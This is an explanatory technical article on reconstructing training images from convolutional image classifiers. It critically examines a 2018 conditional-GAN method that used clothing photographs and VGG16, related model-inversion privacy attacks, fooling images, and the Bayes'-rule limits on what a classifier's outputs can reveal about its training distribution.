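# Reconstructing representative training samples from convolutional image classifiers

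## What does it mean to reconstruct a training sample from an image classifier?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "goldfish" or "Labrador retriever". Its developers collect labelled photographs, called training images, and use a computer to adjust millions of numbers inside the program until its outputs match the labels. They can then publish the program while keeping the photographs private. Reconstruction means trying to produce pictures like the training images from the finished classifier, and a picture produced this way is also called a reconstruction.

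Chaplygin and Chacksfield (2018), in *A Method for Restoring the Training Set Distribution in an Image Classifier*, tried to reconstruct training samples from a widely used classifier, using unrelated clothing photographs. Their reconstructed "Labradors" were surrounded by grass and trees, and they concluded that the classifier responds to more than the dog. Whether that follows depends on what a classifier computes and what "reconstruction" means.

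### From pixels to probabilities

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional classifier processes this grid with filters, which are small blocks of weights that often cover only 3×3 pixels. It slides each filter across the picture, multiplies the weights at each position by the values underneath, and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the picture matches the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Each layer applies many filters, and the next layer slides its own filters over the resulting stack of maps, so later maps respond to combinations of simpler patterns. Between layers, the classifier sets negative values to zero, and after some layers it also shrinks the maps by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block. The final layers combine the remaining values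 into one number per class, the class score $S_c$.

A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

Suppose there are only three classes and a picture gets the scores 5, 3 and 1. The probabilities are then 86.7%, 11.7% and 1.6%. Researchers call the highest probability the classifier's confidence. Since the probabilities always add up to one over the listed classes, the classifier has no output for "none of these", and even a picture of television static gets a label.

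The 2018 experiment used VGG16, a classifier with sixteen layers of weights and 138 million adjustable numbers. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) described it in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* and released it to the public. Its training images came from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. A fixed portion of ImageNet with 1,000 classes became the standard test for image classifiers.

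The training distribution gives the probability that any particular picture would end up in such a collection. Nobody wrote this distribution down for ImageNet; it resulted from how the images were collected. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure in detail. The collectors queried image search engines with the name of each class, repeated the queries in languages including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, and paid online workers to confirm that the object was in the picture. They encouraged the workers to accept cluttered scenes and partly hidden objects. This yielded 1,281,167 training images, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. Of the classes, 120 are dog breeds.

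So the "Labrador" part of the training distribution covers the Labradors that people photograph and search engines return, rather than all Labradors. It also covers much besides dogs. In the validation images, which were collected by the same procedure, one instance of the labelled object fills 35.8% of the picture on average. Much of the rest is context, such as grass, furniture and people. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that some ImageNet classes are places, such as lakesides and valleys. A classifier that ignored scenery would do badly on those classes.

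### Changing the picture instead of the weights

Training relies on gradients. For every weight, the computer works out how much the error would change if that weight moved slightly, and then moves it in the helpful direction. The same calculation can be run on the picture. With the weights fixed, it gives for every pixel value the change in a class score that a small change in that value would cause. This is the input gradient, $\partial S_c/\partial x$, where $x$ is the image. Adding a small multiple of it to the image raises the score, and many repetitions raise it a great deal:

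$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this to an ImageNet classifier. They started from an image of zeros and maximised $S_c(x) - \lambda\lVert x\rVert^2$, whose second term penalises large pixel values. They used the score instead of the softmax probability because a class's probability can rise without its score rising. In the three-class example, lowering the second score from 3 to 0 raises the first class's probability from 86.7% to 97.6%, although the first score stays the same. A search on probabilities can therefore succeed by removing traces of cats without improving the dog. Their images showed several aspects of a class jumbled together in one frame.

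The same paper also introduced the use of the input gradient to make an attribution map, which scores how much each region of a given image contributed to the output. The method computes the gradient of one class score at a real photograph and displays its size at each pixel as a heat map. Zhou and Kainz (2018), in *Efficient Image Evidence Analysis of CNN Classification Results*, point out that this gradient measures only sensitivity to individual pixels and leaves out how pixels act together. Other attribution techniques cover part of the picture and record the change in the prediction, or, like Grad-CAM, use the last set of feature maps. All of these techniques explain the classifier's response to a picture that somebody already has.

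### Copy, typical example or random draw

People use "reconstruction" for three different aims, and it is easy to achieve one and claim another. Take the Labrador class.

An exact reconstruction would reproduce a particular photograph from the training set, down to details such as a boot at the left edge. Anyone who has the training set can easily check for a match. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) pursue this aim in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* and distinguish it from model inversion, the privacy literature's name for recovering information about training data from a trained model. In their account, model inversion of image classifiers produces images that are similar in meaning to the training images but aren't copies of any of them.

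A class-representative sample is a picture that is typical of a class in the training set, such as Labradors. It doesn't have to match any particular training image, and a detail that isn't typical of the class, such as a boot, would count against it. One good picture is enough, and a person who knows dogs can judge whether it looks like a typical Labrador.

Showing that reconstructions are random draws from the class's training distribution is harder, because it takes many images. The
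shares that show black dogs, puppies, dogs indoors, badly lit dogs, dogs half out of the frame, or incidental objects such as a boot should match the shares in the training distribution. A generator that produced a hundred yellow Labradors on grass would have produced a hundred class-representative samples, but it would have failed as a source of random draws unless the training photographs were that uniform.

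Chaplygin and Chacksfield write about restoring a distribution, which suggests random draws. But they show only a few pictures for each class and report no counts, so their evidence could support at most the claim that the pictures are representative.

### Why anyone would want a reconstruction

Attribution maps require suitable photographs, which the person examining a classifier may not have. Such photographs are easy to get for ImageNet, but Chaplygin and Chacksfield consider cases such as a digital lock that opens to an iris, a retina or a face, where an outsider may barely know what the training pictures looked like. They also suggest that seeing the training distribution would help someone decide whether an existing classifier suits a new problem.

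Reconstructions that help an examiner can also harm the people in the pictures. Haim and colleagues give the example of a medical device that contains a model trained on sensitive records. An attacker who recovers those records from the model has violated the patients' privacy. Exact copies are the obvious danger, but a reconstruction can sometimes do harm even when it is far from exact. In a face recogniser, each class is a person, so a class-representative sample is already a likeness of someone.

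### Confident answers to meaningless pictures

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) identified the first obstacle to reconstruction, which is that a classifier can label a picture with near-certainty even when a person recognises nothing in it. The paper mainly studied AlexNet, a convolutional network older than VGG16 and trained on the same ImageNet photographs. AlexNet misclassified 42.6% of its test photographs, compared with roughly a quarter for VGG16.

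For most of the work they used an evolutionary algorithm, which needs no gradients. The algorithm altered images at random and kept a new image whenever AlexNet gave it a higher probability for some class than it had given any earlier image. One version started from noise and mutated each pixel value independently. After 20,000 generations the images still looked like static. The median confidence over the 1,000 classes was only 21.59%, so the search had failed for most classes. But AlexNet assigned static to 45 of the classes with at least 99% confidence.

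The second version drew each image with a small network that computes a pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetry and repetition. This worked far better, reaching a median confidence of 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Real validation photographs got a median of 60.3%, or 86.7% counting only those that AlexNet classified correctly, so confidence alone could not distinguish the evolved patterns from real photographs. People who did not know the intended label could not name the patterns, although many contained some features of the class. The "starfish" had the animal's orange and the blue of water, the "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "remote control" had a grid of buttons. Gradient ascent on the softmax output produced a third kind of picture, also mostly unrecognisable, with 99.99% confidence.

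Pictures like these are called fooling images because the classifier confidently assigns them to a class that a person would not. The same drawing method can also produce recognisable objects. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had used it to breed such images by picking the ones they liked, and AlexNet often labelled the results much as the visitors did. The search could therefore have found recognisable pictures, but AlexNet's probabilities did not particularly steer it towards them.

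Dogs and cats were the hardest classes to fake, and Nguyen and colleagues offer two possible explanations. AlexNet was trained on more images of dogs and cats than of most other things, which may have made it less prone to error on them. Alternatively, the many similar breeds may have made it hard to reach high confidence in any one of them, because a pattern that scores well as a Japanese spaniel also scores well as a Blenheim spaniel, so softmax divides the probability between them.

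They also tried to remove the weakness by adding 9,000 fooling images to the training set as a separate class. For ImageNet, the median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The improvement was narrow, though. The retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into a class for images of that style, because it had learned to detect the drawing method. With a classifier of handwritten digits, fifteen rounds of adding fooling images and retraining did not stop new images from fooling it.

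Their leading hypothesis was that the trouble arises because a classifier learns only $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given a picture $x$. This divides the whole space of possible pictures among the labels, so the region labeled "starfish" may be vastly larger than the small part of it that contains photographs of starfish. A model that also learned $p(x)$, the probability of the picture itself, could be less confident on odd inputs. They could not test this because the generative models of the time did not scale to ImageNet.

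### Adding a judge of plausibility

A reconstruction method therefore needs a prior, an assumption about which images are plausible that does not depend on the classifier. The penalty on large pixel values is a weak prior, and blurring the image slightly at every step is another. Nguyen and colleagues found that such measures made their gradient-ascent images more recognisable but somewhat lowered the classifier's confidence.

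A generative adversarial network, or GAN, supplies a much richer prior by learning it from examples. It consists of two networks. The generator turns random numbers into an image. The discriminator receives sometimes a real image and sometimes a generated one, and outputs a probability that the image is real. Training alternates between the two, so that the discriminator gets better at telling them apart and the generator gets better at passing. In a conditional GAN both networks also receive some further input $x$, such as a label or another picture, and the generator's output has to go with it. Chaplygin and Chacksfield state the objective as

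$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[\log D(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\log(1 - D(x,G(x,z)))]$$

where $y$ is now a real image, $z$ the random numbers, $G$ the generator and $D$ the discriminator. The discriminator's training pushes this quantity up, and the generator's training pushes it down.

"Real" here means similar to the examples given to the discriminator. Someone who had the training images could use those, but would then hardly need a reconstruction. Everyone else needs an auxiliary dataset of their own images to stand in for the unknown ones. The 2018 experiment used pictures of clothing, so the classifier pushed the generator towards images it would label "Labrador" while the discriminator pushed it towards images that resembled clothing.

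Chaplygin and Chacksfield nonetheless claim that the reconstructions are samples from VGG16's training distribution. They also claim that what appears in the reconstructions drives the classifier's decisions, so that trees around a Labrador reveal a reliance on trees. Either claim could be true without the other. Photographs of Labradors may well be full of trees, and a picture with trees would then resemble them even if VGG16 used only the head and coat to recognize the dog. The orange and blue "starfish" strongly influenced AlexNet but looked like no photograph in the training set. Trees might also raise the Labrador score in a synthetic picture with a half-formed dog but make no difference when a real dog fills the frame. Testing the first claim requires comparing the reconstructions with the training photographs, while testing the second requires changing the trees in real photographs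 of Labradors and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

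## How does the 2018 conditional-generator method work, and what did it produce?

Chaplygin and Chacksfield's method closely resembles an earlier privacy attack. In *Estimation of Training Data Distribution from Probabilistic Classifier using Generative Adversarial Networks*, Kusano and Sakuma (2017) considered a developer who trains a classifier on private images but has to release it, for instance because phones must run it without an internet connection. They showed that, under certain conditions, anyone who has the classifier can estimate the distribution of the private images. They called this the Classifier-to-Generator attack and named the GAN that performs it PreImageGAN.

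### The Classifier-to-Generator attack

The preimage of an output is the set of all inputs that lead to it. For a classifier $f$ of handwritten digits, an output $y$ is a list of ten probabilities, and the preimage of "100% three, 0% everything else" contains every picture that gets exactly those values. The goal of PreImageGAN is to produce random draws from this set, following the distribution

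$$P(X \mid f(X)=y)$$

which is the probability of a picture $X$ given that the classifier's output for it is $y$. Someone who enters "100% three" should get threes as varied as those in the training set.

The preimage can also contain fooling images such as static, so the attack needs an auxiliary dataset as well as the classifier. *Estimating Training Data From Gait Identification* (Ehara, Niitsuma and Yagi, 2021) describes the procedure. The attacker runs every auxiliary image through the classifier and uses the resulting probabilities in place of a label, so the attacker does not need to know what the classes stand for. The generator turns random numbers and a list of probabilities into a picture, and the discriminator compares these pictures with the auxiliary images. The classifier, whose weights stay fixed, also processes each generated picture. Training tries to minimize the generator's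 loss, which increases as the classifier's output gets further from the list the generator received.

In symbols, with $x$ for an auxiliary image and $z$ for the random numbers, the objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[D(x,f(x))] - \mathbb{E}_{z,y}[D(G(z,y),f(G(z,y)))] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z,y}[\ell(f(G(z,y)),y)]$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between two lists of probabilities and $\lambda$ sets how much that difference counts. (The formula that Ehara and colleagues print has a stray $D$ in the last term. Their text also says that the discriminator receives no label, although their formula gives it one.) The discriminator here outputs a score of any size instead of a probability, and training limits how steeply the score can change from one picture to the next. This variant, called a Wasserstein GAN, reduces the risk of mode collapse, in which a generator produces nearly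 the same picture every time.

Kusano and Sakuma claimed that the attack works even for a class of which the attacker has no examples, and they demonstrated this on a digit classifier. Presumably the generator learns from other characters how a picture changes as the classifier's output changes, and applies this to the missing digit. If so, the other characters must be similar enough to the missing digit. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Diverse ML Models by Ensemble Inversion*, Wang and Kurz (2021) object that the attack's quality depends on overlap between the auxiliary dataset and the original training data.

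Chaplygin and Chacksfield, who knew the attack from an anonymous manuscript, had made much the same complaint. They noted that the attack used very similar datasets for both purposes, which implies that the attacker already understands the training data well. Their own method was meant to work with auxiliary images that have little in common with the training images.

### A blank garment as the starting point

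The two worked in a data science group at the clothing company PVH. Their assignment was to create prints for body-wear that recall an object from nature without repeating its exact details, and the designers started from a blank piece of clothing. This explains several features of the method that would be strange if the only goal were reconstruction.

Chaplygin and Chacksfield chose a conditional GAN because an ordinary GAN, whose generator starts from random numbers alone, could not restore a distribution of unknown nature when they tried one. They instead gave the generator a photograph to alter, which they called the substrate image.

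Their auxiliary dataset contained about 2,800 pictures of Tommy Hilfiger body-wear. To add variety, they mirrored pictures, swapped the colour channels, or set one channel to its maximum where this did not erase any detail. The same garment could therefore appear in several colours.

The experimenters selected five of VGG16's 1,000 classes: Labrador, tandem bicycle, horse-cart, goldfish and toilet seat. They trained one generator to produce all five. For each batch of training images, the computer picked one class at random, with equal chances, and encoded it as a five-entry target vector $\vec t$, with $(1,0,0,0,0)$ standing for Labrador. The equal chances set the class proportions in the output, so these can't be used to infer the proportions in VGG16's training set.

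### From garment and class to picture

The first half of the generator takes the 512×512-pixel substrate image and applies 4×4 convolution filters that move two positions at a time, so each layer halves the width and height. This yields feature maps of the garment at sizes from 128×128 down to 16×16. The second half doubles the width and height at each layer until the output is 512×512 again.

The second half starts from a stack of five 8×8 grids, one for each class, which Chaplygin and Chacksfield call the tiled class input. The active class's grid contains 64 random numbers from a mixture of two bell curves, one centred on 1 and the other on −1. The other four grids contain only zeros. The position of the filled grid determines which class the generator produces, and the numbers in it vary the result, so the same garment can lead to different "Labradors". Each cell corresponds to a 64×64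 region of the finished picture.

In its second half, the generator enlarges the picture and adds the garment's feature maps to layers of matching size. Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox had introduced this arrangement, called a U-Net, for marking structures in medical images. Its shortcuts let outlines, seams and folds bypass a much smaller representation, so the generator can easily copy the garment and alter only part of it. The last layer limits pixel values to between −1 and 1, which presumably correspond to black and white.

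The discriminator follows a design called PatchGAN, which scores each small patch of a picture separately instead of scoring the whole picture at once. It receives the substrate image together with the generator's output. Chaplygin and Chacksfield believe that the method can cope with a distant auxiliary dataset because the discriminator only determines whether a picture looks like a photograph of a real object. Scoring patches makes this more plausible, because fur and fabric can have similar sharpness, shading and grain even though a dog and a garment have different outlines. However, all the real examples during training were clothes, so the discriminator could learn to reject leaves or fur.

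A conditional discriminator needs real pairs of images to compare with the generated pairs, but the paper does not specify what each substrate image was paired with in the real pairs. If it was the same garment photograph, the discriminator could recognise generated pairs by any difference between their two images. It would then discourage every alteration, even one that looked photographic.

### The class term

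The method uses the classifier, VGG16, in a loss term called $L_{VGG}$. Training keeps VGG16's weights fixed and uses its input gradient to adjust the generator. One part of the loss term rewards the presence of the wanted class, and the other penalises the presence of unwanted classes.

For the wanted class, the computer shrinks the whole picture to VGG16's input size and reads off the probabilities $\vec c_r$. For the unwanted classes, it cuts three random squares of 224×224 pixels out of the full-size picture and gets the probabilities $\vec c_1$, $\vec c_2$ and $\vec c_3$. The shortfalls are

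$$P(\vec v)=|\vec t-\vec v|\odot\vec t, \qquad N(\vec v)=|\vec t-\vec v|\odot(\mathbf 1-\vec t)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. $P$ keeps only the gap between the wanted class's probability and 1, and $N$ keeps only the probabilities of the unwanted classes. A function $L$ converts such a vector into a cost:

$$L(\vec x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(x_i-\log(1-x_i)\bigr)$$

The two parts of the term are then

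$$L_p=L(P(\vec c_r)), \qquad L_n=\max_{j=1,2,3} L(N(\vec c_j)), \qquad L_{VGG}=L_p+L_n$$

These formulas correct two misprints in the paper. The paper labels both parts $L_n$, so $L_p$ appears in the sum undefined, and it lists the crops as $\vec c_1, \vec c_2, \vec c_2$. The surrounding text makes the intended formulas clear.

It makes sense to score the whole picture for the wanted class and crops for the unwanted ones. A crop covers only 19% of the picture's area. If every crop had to contain a Labrador, the generator would have to fill the garment with many small dogs or pieces of dog, whereas scoring the whole picture leaves room for one large animal. Unwanted objects should be absent everywhere, but shrinking the picture could hide them, since a goldfish 60 pixels long would shrink to 26. The probabilities for the whole picture also add up to one, so once "Labrador" reaches 90%, all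 the other classes together have at most 10%, even if a small goldfish is still visible in a corner. A crop around that corner would reveal it. Because $L_n$ takes the maximum, only the worst of the three crops counts. Chaplygin and Chacksfield say that this design kept the generator from merging all the categories and showing them at once.

To see how strongly the class term acts, take five classes, natural logarithms and the weight of 50 that the term has in the total loss. If the wanted class has probability $p$, the other four entries of $P$ are zero and the weighted cost is

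$$50\cdot\tfrac15\bigl[(1-p)-\ln p\bigr]=10\bigl[(1-p)-\ln p\bigr]$$

The logarithm keeps the cost sensitive to the class score $S_c$ when the class probability $p$ is very low. In that range, raising the score a little hardly changes $p$, so a cost that depended only on $1-p$ would give the generator almost no guidance at the start of training. With the logarithm, the cost falls by $10(1-p^2)$ per unit of score, which is largest when $p$ is smallest.

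| Probability of wanted class | Weighted cost | Fall in cost per unit of score | The same without the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56 | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

When the probability is 1%, the logarithm makes the guidance about a hundred times stronger. At 90%, there is little left to gain, and the other loss terms influence the picture more.

The class term has two weaknesses. It uses probabilities instead of scores, so the generator can reduce the loss just by removing evidence for other classes. $L_n$ also covers only the other four selected classes, so a crop that VGG16 labels "golden retriever" or "picket fence" adds nothing to it.

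### Keeping the garment and the white background

Two further terms come from the commercial assignment. The designers wanted a white background, so the masking loss $L_m=\mathbf 1-M(G)$ penalises any other colour there, where $M(G)$ is the part of the output that the mask selects. The paper calls $\mathbf 1$ the unit matrix, which normally has ones only on its diagonal, but the formula needs a matrix filled with ones. The loss is then 0 for a white pixel and 1 for a mid-grey one.

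The substrate loss keeps the output close to the original garment:

$$L_s=|T-G|-\log\left(1-\left|\frac{T-G}{2}\right|^2\right)$$

$G$ is the generated picture and $T$ is the target, evidently the substrate image. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, so two pixels can differ by at most 2, and the logarithm makes the cost rise without limit as a pixel goes from pure black to pure white. The total loss is

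$$L = 3L_{cGAN}+10L_m+50L_{VGG}+150L_s$$

where $L_{cGAN}$ is the conditional GAN objective from the previous section. Chaplygin and Chacksfield say only that these ratios gave good results in practice.

The terms have different ranges, so their weights alone don't show which one dominates, but a rough calculation helps. The paper gives $L_s$ for each pixel and doesn't say how to combine the pixels, so suppose the method averages them. Changing a pixel from white to mid-grey, a difference of 1, adds $1-\ln 0.75\approx1.29$ to that pixel's $L_s$. If the whole picture changes that much, the weighted loss rises by 193. Raising the Labrador probability from 1% to 90% lowers the weighted loss by 54, which can offset a change from white to mid-grey on at most about 28% of the picture.

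VGG16 recognises both a garment with a dog-like print and a real ImageNet photograph of a Labrador as a Labrador, but the photograph has a much higher substrate loss. The print alters a quarter of the picture by this amount, so the garment's substrate loss is about 48, and its class loss at 90% probability is 2. An ordinary photograph is mostly darker where the clothing picture has white background, so an average difference of about 1 is realistic, which would give a substrate loss of at least 193. The white-background term would add to that, and summing the pixels instead of averaging them would make the gap far larger.

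The training objective favours the printed garment over a genuine training image. Even a perfectly trained generator would not produce samples from VGG16's training distribution, because two of the objective's four terms pull its images away from that distribution. The objective was reasonable for the company, which wanted printed clothes, but it conflicts with the claim in the paper's title that the method restores the training set distribution.

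### What the generators produced

Training ran for 200,000 steps with one to three pictures per step, so each of the 2,800 garments appeared between about 70 and 210 times in one version or another. The training took 5 to 15 hours on a single NVIDIA Titan Xp graphics card, so a good gaming computer could have run the experiment.

The paper shows captioned pictures for all five classes. The "Labrador" pictures include green grass or leaves and tree-like structures, which are "also considered as a 'Labrador'", according to the caption. The tandem bicycle appears with the silhouette of a person or parts of a body, the horse-cart with grass and ground, and the toilet seat with pipes. Only the goldfish has no such additions and is, in the caption's words, "pretty clearly identified".

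These additions are the most interesting result because the other parts of the method do little to explain them. Pictures of body-wear are unlikely to contain lawns or plumbing, the white-background term penalises scenery around the garment, and the substrate term penalises any change. The greenery therefore most likely comes from the class term, which would mean that green, tree-like shapes raised VGG16's Labrador probability in these synthetic pictures. One would also expect photographs from a search engine to show riders on tandems and pipes near toilets. Body parts are weaker evidence of the class term's influence than pipes, since a garment is already torso-shaped and a model may have worn it in the original picture.

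Chaplygin and Chacksfield conclude that VGG16 responds to "artefacts that do not have a direct relation to the predicted category", and they attribute this to redundancy in the classifier, a poor training set, or both. Pictures of this kind do not establish that conclusion, because the trees could have appeared for other reasons and nobody removed them to measure the effect.

A second version of the method converted the generated picture to greyscale before VGG16 processed it. This gave better results, which the two researchers attribute to a weaker "adversarial effect" when the picture must also look like body-wear. The results likely improved because the generator could no longer raise the Labrador probability with a tint alone and had to draw more of the shape. This version produced an aircraft carrier with water and sky, a toilet seat with pipes, a horse-cart, a rooster, a salamander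 and a Siamese cat. Since VGG16 received no colour information, any colour in these pictures came from the garments and the discriminator. Blue around the aircraft carrier would therefore not show that VGG16 associates carriers with blue, although the tones and textures of waves could still have affected its classification.

They also combined classes in single pictures, such as a train with a salamander, a fish with a rabbit, or a dog with a train and a goldfish. If three classes are equally probable, each can reach a probability of at most a third. ImageNet is unlikely to contain many photographs of such blends. The method produced them because it lowers whatever loss the experimenters set, whether or not the result resembles any training image.

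A single generator could handle up to 24 classes. With more, it mixed details from different classes and the objects became unrecognisable. Covering all of VGG16's classes would therefore take at least 42 generators, which is tedious but possible. The formula may contribute to this limit. $L$ divides by the number of classes, so with 24 classes the penalty for a wanted probability of 1% is only about 12 instead of 56, while the substrate loss stays the same. The two researchers tried different ratios of the loss terms, but they do not say whether they increased the class weight as they added classes. It is therefore hard to tell whether the generator was too small or the class term had become too weak.

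For a third version, they enlarged the output to 1024×1024 pixels and no longer required VGG16 to be fully confident, which gave more pleasing patterns. They also required every random crop to contain the wanted class, which predictably produced repeating patterns instead of single objects. The classes included turtle, flamingo, bee, hamster, jaguar, zebra and panda, and the panda pattern included a tree. According to the caption, VGG16 clearly treats the tree as part of the class "even without requirement of 100% confidence". This weakens the objection that scenery appears only when the generator is pushed to gain the last few percent of confidence. But if a crop has no room for a whole panda, the crop requirement forces the generator to put something else panda-related there. A tree may be an easy way to do that, even if VGG16 would have recognised a complete panda without one.

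Chaplygin and Chacksfield mention only briefly the version they recommend for reconstructing training data, the task in their paper's title. It uses a technique similar to Grad-CAM to find the regions of the picture that activate VGG16 most, and masks the picture accordingly. They say that this separated the generated object from the garment more clearly. The company could not use this version because it wanted the print to merge smoothly with the fabric. As a result, most of the published pictures come from versions suited to clothing design, and the paper gives no separate results for the masked version.

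### Pictures without measurements

The paper contains no measurements of its results, such as how confident VGG16 was about the pictures, how many attempts failed, or how close the pictures come to ImageNet photographs of the same class. The captions also influence what readers look for, and someone who expected a different class might not see "tree-like structures". An easy test would have been to ask people who did not know the intended class what they saw in the pictures.

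Wang and Kurz used a separate classifier to measure how often generated images showed the intended class. They attacked classifiers of handwritten digits, using handwritten letters as the auxiliary dataset. The separate classifier had a different design and was trained on 10,000 digits that the attacked classifiers had not been trained on. The generator then produced 10,000 images, spread evenly over the ten digits, and Wang and Kurz counted how often the separate classifier recognised the intended digit. A picture that exploits a quirk of the attacked classifier is less likely to pass this test. Accuracy was higher with the letters than without any auxiliary images, although letters and digits share no classes. Another ImageNet classifier could have tested the 2018 method's images in the same way. It would have caught many fooling images, but it might have missed some, because two classifiers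 trained on the same photographs may both rely on grass.

Ehara and colleagues applied a simplified PreImageGAN to a classifier that identifies people by their gait from blurry silhouettes, each averaged over one full walking cycle. The attacker learns only which person the classifier ranks first, without any probabilities, and has auxiliary silhouettes only of people outside the classifier's training set. When the generator had 110 people to imitate and 364 auxiliary silhouettes, its pictures got the intended label only 2.2% of the time on average. By storing every picture that succeeded at any point during the generator's training, Ehara and colleagues obtained at least one success for 92 of the 110 people, and for 107 in a run with only 36 auxiliary silhouettes.

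The 2018 attack almost always got the intended label from the attacked classifier, which was its definition of success. But the pictures looked so much like the attacker's own 36 silhouettes that a person could not always tell which were generated. An attacker could use them to fool the classifier, which is a serious weakness in a security system, but they may reveal very little about how the 110 people walk. The same could happen with clothing and with VGG16, where a generated picture could get a high Labrador probability even if its appearance came mostly from the auxiliary dataset.

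Chaplygin and Chacksfield acknowledge part of this problem. They say their approach is restricted because the auxiliary images must contain the style that the generated object should inherit. It worked for VGG16, they say, because they knew that its training images were photographs, as were their clothing pictures. Although the clothing was unrelated to the training images in subject, the experiment therefore relied on knowing their medium in advance. An outsider might not know this for the locks that they mention as an application. If a lock's developers had trained it on infrared scans of irises, colour photographs of underwear would push the generator towards the wrong kind of picture, and nothing in the result would reveal the mistake.

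They left tests with other auxiliary datasets and other classifiers to future research. One such test would replace the clothing images with photographs of furniture. If trees still appeared around the Labradors, it would be harder to attribute them to the choice of auxiliary dataset, but if they disappeared, the 2018 pictures would be weaker evidence about VGG16 than their captions suggest.

No independent group appears to have published a replication. The closest later work, *Patch-MI* (2023), pursues the same goal with a different method. It still lists the need for auxiliary data that closely resembles the private dataset as a weakness of GAN-based model inversion, five years after Chaplygin and Chacksfield said they had removed that need. *Patch-MI* reconstructs characteristics of the private images by combining patches of auxiliary images, using a GAN that also works on patches, and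 claims success even when the two datasets have dissimilar distributions. This somewhat supports the idea that small patches carry over between subjects better than whole pictures do, but it does not test whether VGG16, a set of clothing photographs and the 2018 loss would again produce Labradors among trees.

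## Can a classifier's outputs determine the distribution of its training images?

Some weaknesses of the 2018 method come from its particular loss terms, and a better design could avoid them. But any method that relies only on a classifier's outputs also faces a limit that follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability:

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}$$

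Here $p(x\mid y)$ is the distribution of pictures within class $y$, which is what someone reconstructing Labradors wants to draw from. The classifier's output is $p(y\mid x)$. The other two terms describe the training collection: $p(x)$ gives how common a picture is in it, whatever its label, and $p(y)$ is the class's share of it. Within one class $p(y)$ is the same for every picture, so

$$p(x\mid y)\propto p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$$

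and the classifier supplies only the first factor.

Ordinary training does little to make a classifier store the second factor, $p(x)$. It minimises the average of $-\log p(y\mid x)$ over the training images. Common images count for more in this average, but the best output for any image is the fraction of such images that have the label, which doesn't depend on how common they are. A network of limited size will fit common images better than rare ones, so its outputs can contain some information about $p(x)$, but they don't give $p(x)$ directly.

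In the student project *Use Classifier as Generator*, Li (2022) wanted to generate handwritten digits from an ordinary classifier by maximising $p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$. The classifier provided only the first factor. For the second, Li had to go back to the dataset, compute the average image, and penalise distance from it. The digits were recognisable, but when the penalty was too strong they all looked like the average.

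### One classifier, two collections

Suppose a classifier gives a Labrador probability of 0.99 to pictures of a dog on grass, 0.9 to a dog without grass, 0.2 to grass alone, and 0.01 to pictures with neither. Suppose also that these probabilities are exactly right, so that 20% of the pictures of grass alone are labelled "Labrador", perhaps because the dog is hidden behind a bush. This classifier could have been trained on a collection where most dogs are on grass, or on a very different one where most dogs are indoors and most lawns are empty.

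| Kind of picture | Labrador probability | Share of outdoor-dog collection | Share of its "Labradors" | Share of indoor-dog collection | Share of its "Labradors" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 0.99 | 45% | 88.2% | 5% | 9.1% |
| Dog without grass | 0.9 | 5% | 8.9% | 45% | 74.3% |
| Grass alone | 0.2 | 5% | 2.0% | 45% | 16.5% |
| Neither | 0.01 | 45% | 0.9% | 5% | 0.1% |

The "Labradors" columns follow from Bayes' rule. For dogs on grass in the outdoor-dog collection, 0.45 × 0.99 = 0.4455, which is 88.2% of 0.505, the sum of the four such products. Adding the two rows with grass gives the share of Labrador-labelled pictures that contain grass, which is about 90% in the outdoor-dog collection but only about 26% in the indoor-dog collection. Dogs appear in half of all pictures in both collections, and so does grass, so even knowing these overall shares would not be enough to distinguish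 the collections.

Searching for the picture with the highest Labrador probability produces a dog on grass in both cases. This shows that the classifier responds to grass, which raises the probability from 0.9 to 0.99 when there is a dog and from 0.01 to 0.2 when there isn't. But only one in eleven Labrador-labelled pictures in the indoor-dog collection looks like the result. If VGG16 behaved like this classifier, Chaplygin and Chacksfield would be right that it responds to greenery, but a reader who inferred that most of its training Labradors stood among trees could be badly wrong.

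The outputs do determine one comparison between a class and everything else:

$$\frac{p(x\mid \text{Labrador})}{p(x\mid \text{other})}=\frac{p(\text{Labrador}\mid x)}{p(\text{other}\mid x)}\times\frac{p(\text{other})}{p(\text{Labrador})}$$

The last fraction is the same for every picture, so apart from that factor, an accurate classifier's outputs show how much more common a kind of picture is inside the class than outside it. In the outdoor-dog collection, dogs on grass are 97 times as common among "Labradors" as among other pictures. In the indoor-dog collection, they are 83 times as common. These ratios are close, even though dogs on grass make up 88% of the "Labradors" in the outdoor collection and 9% in the indoor one. Trees in a reconstruction could therefore suggest, at most, that trees were more common with Labradors than with other classes in the training images.

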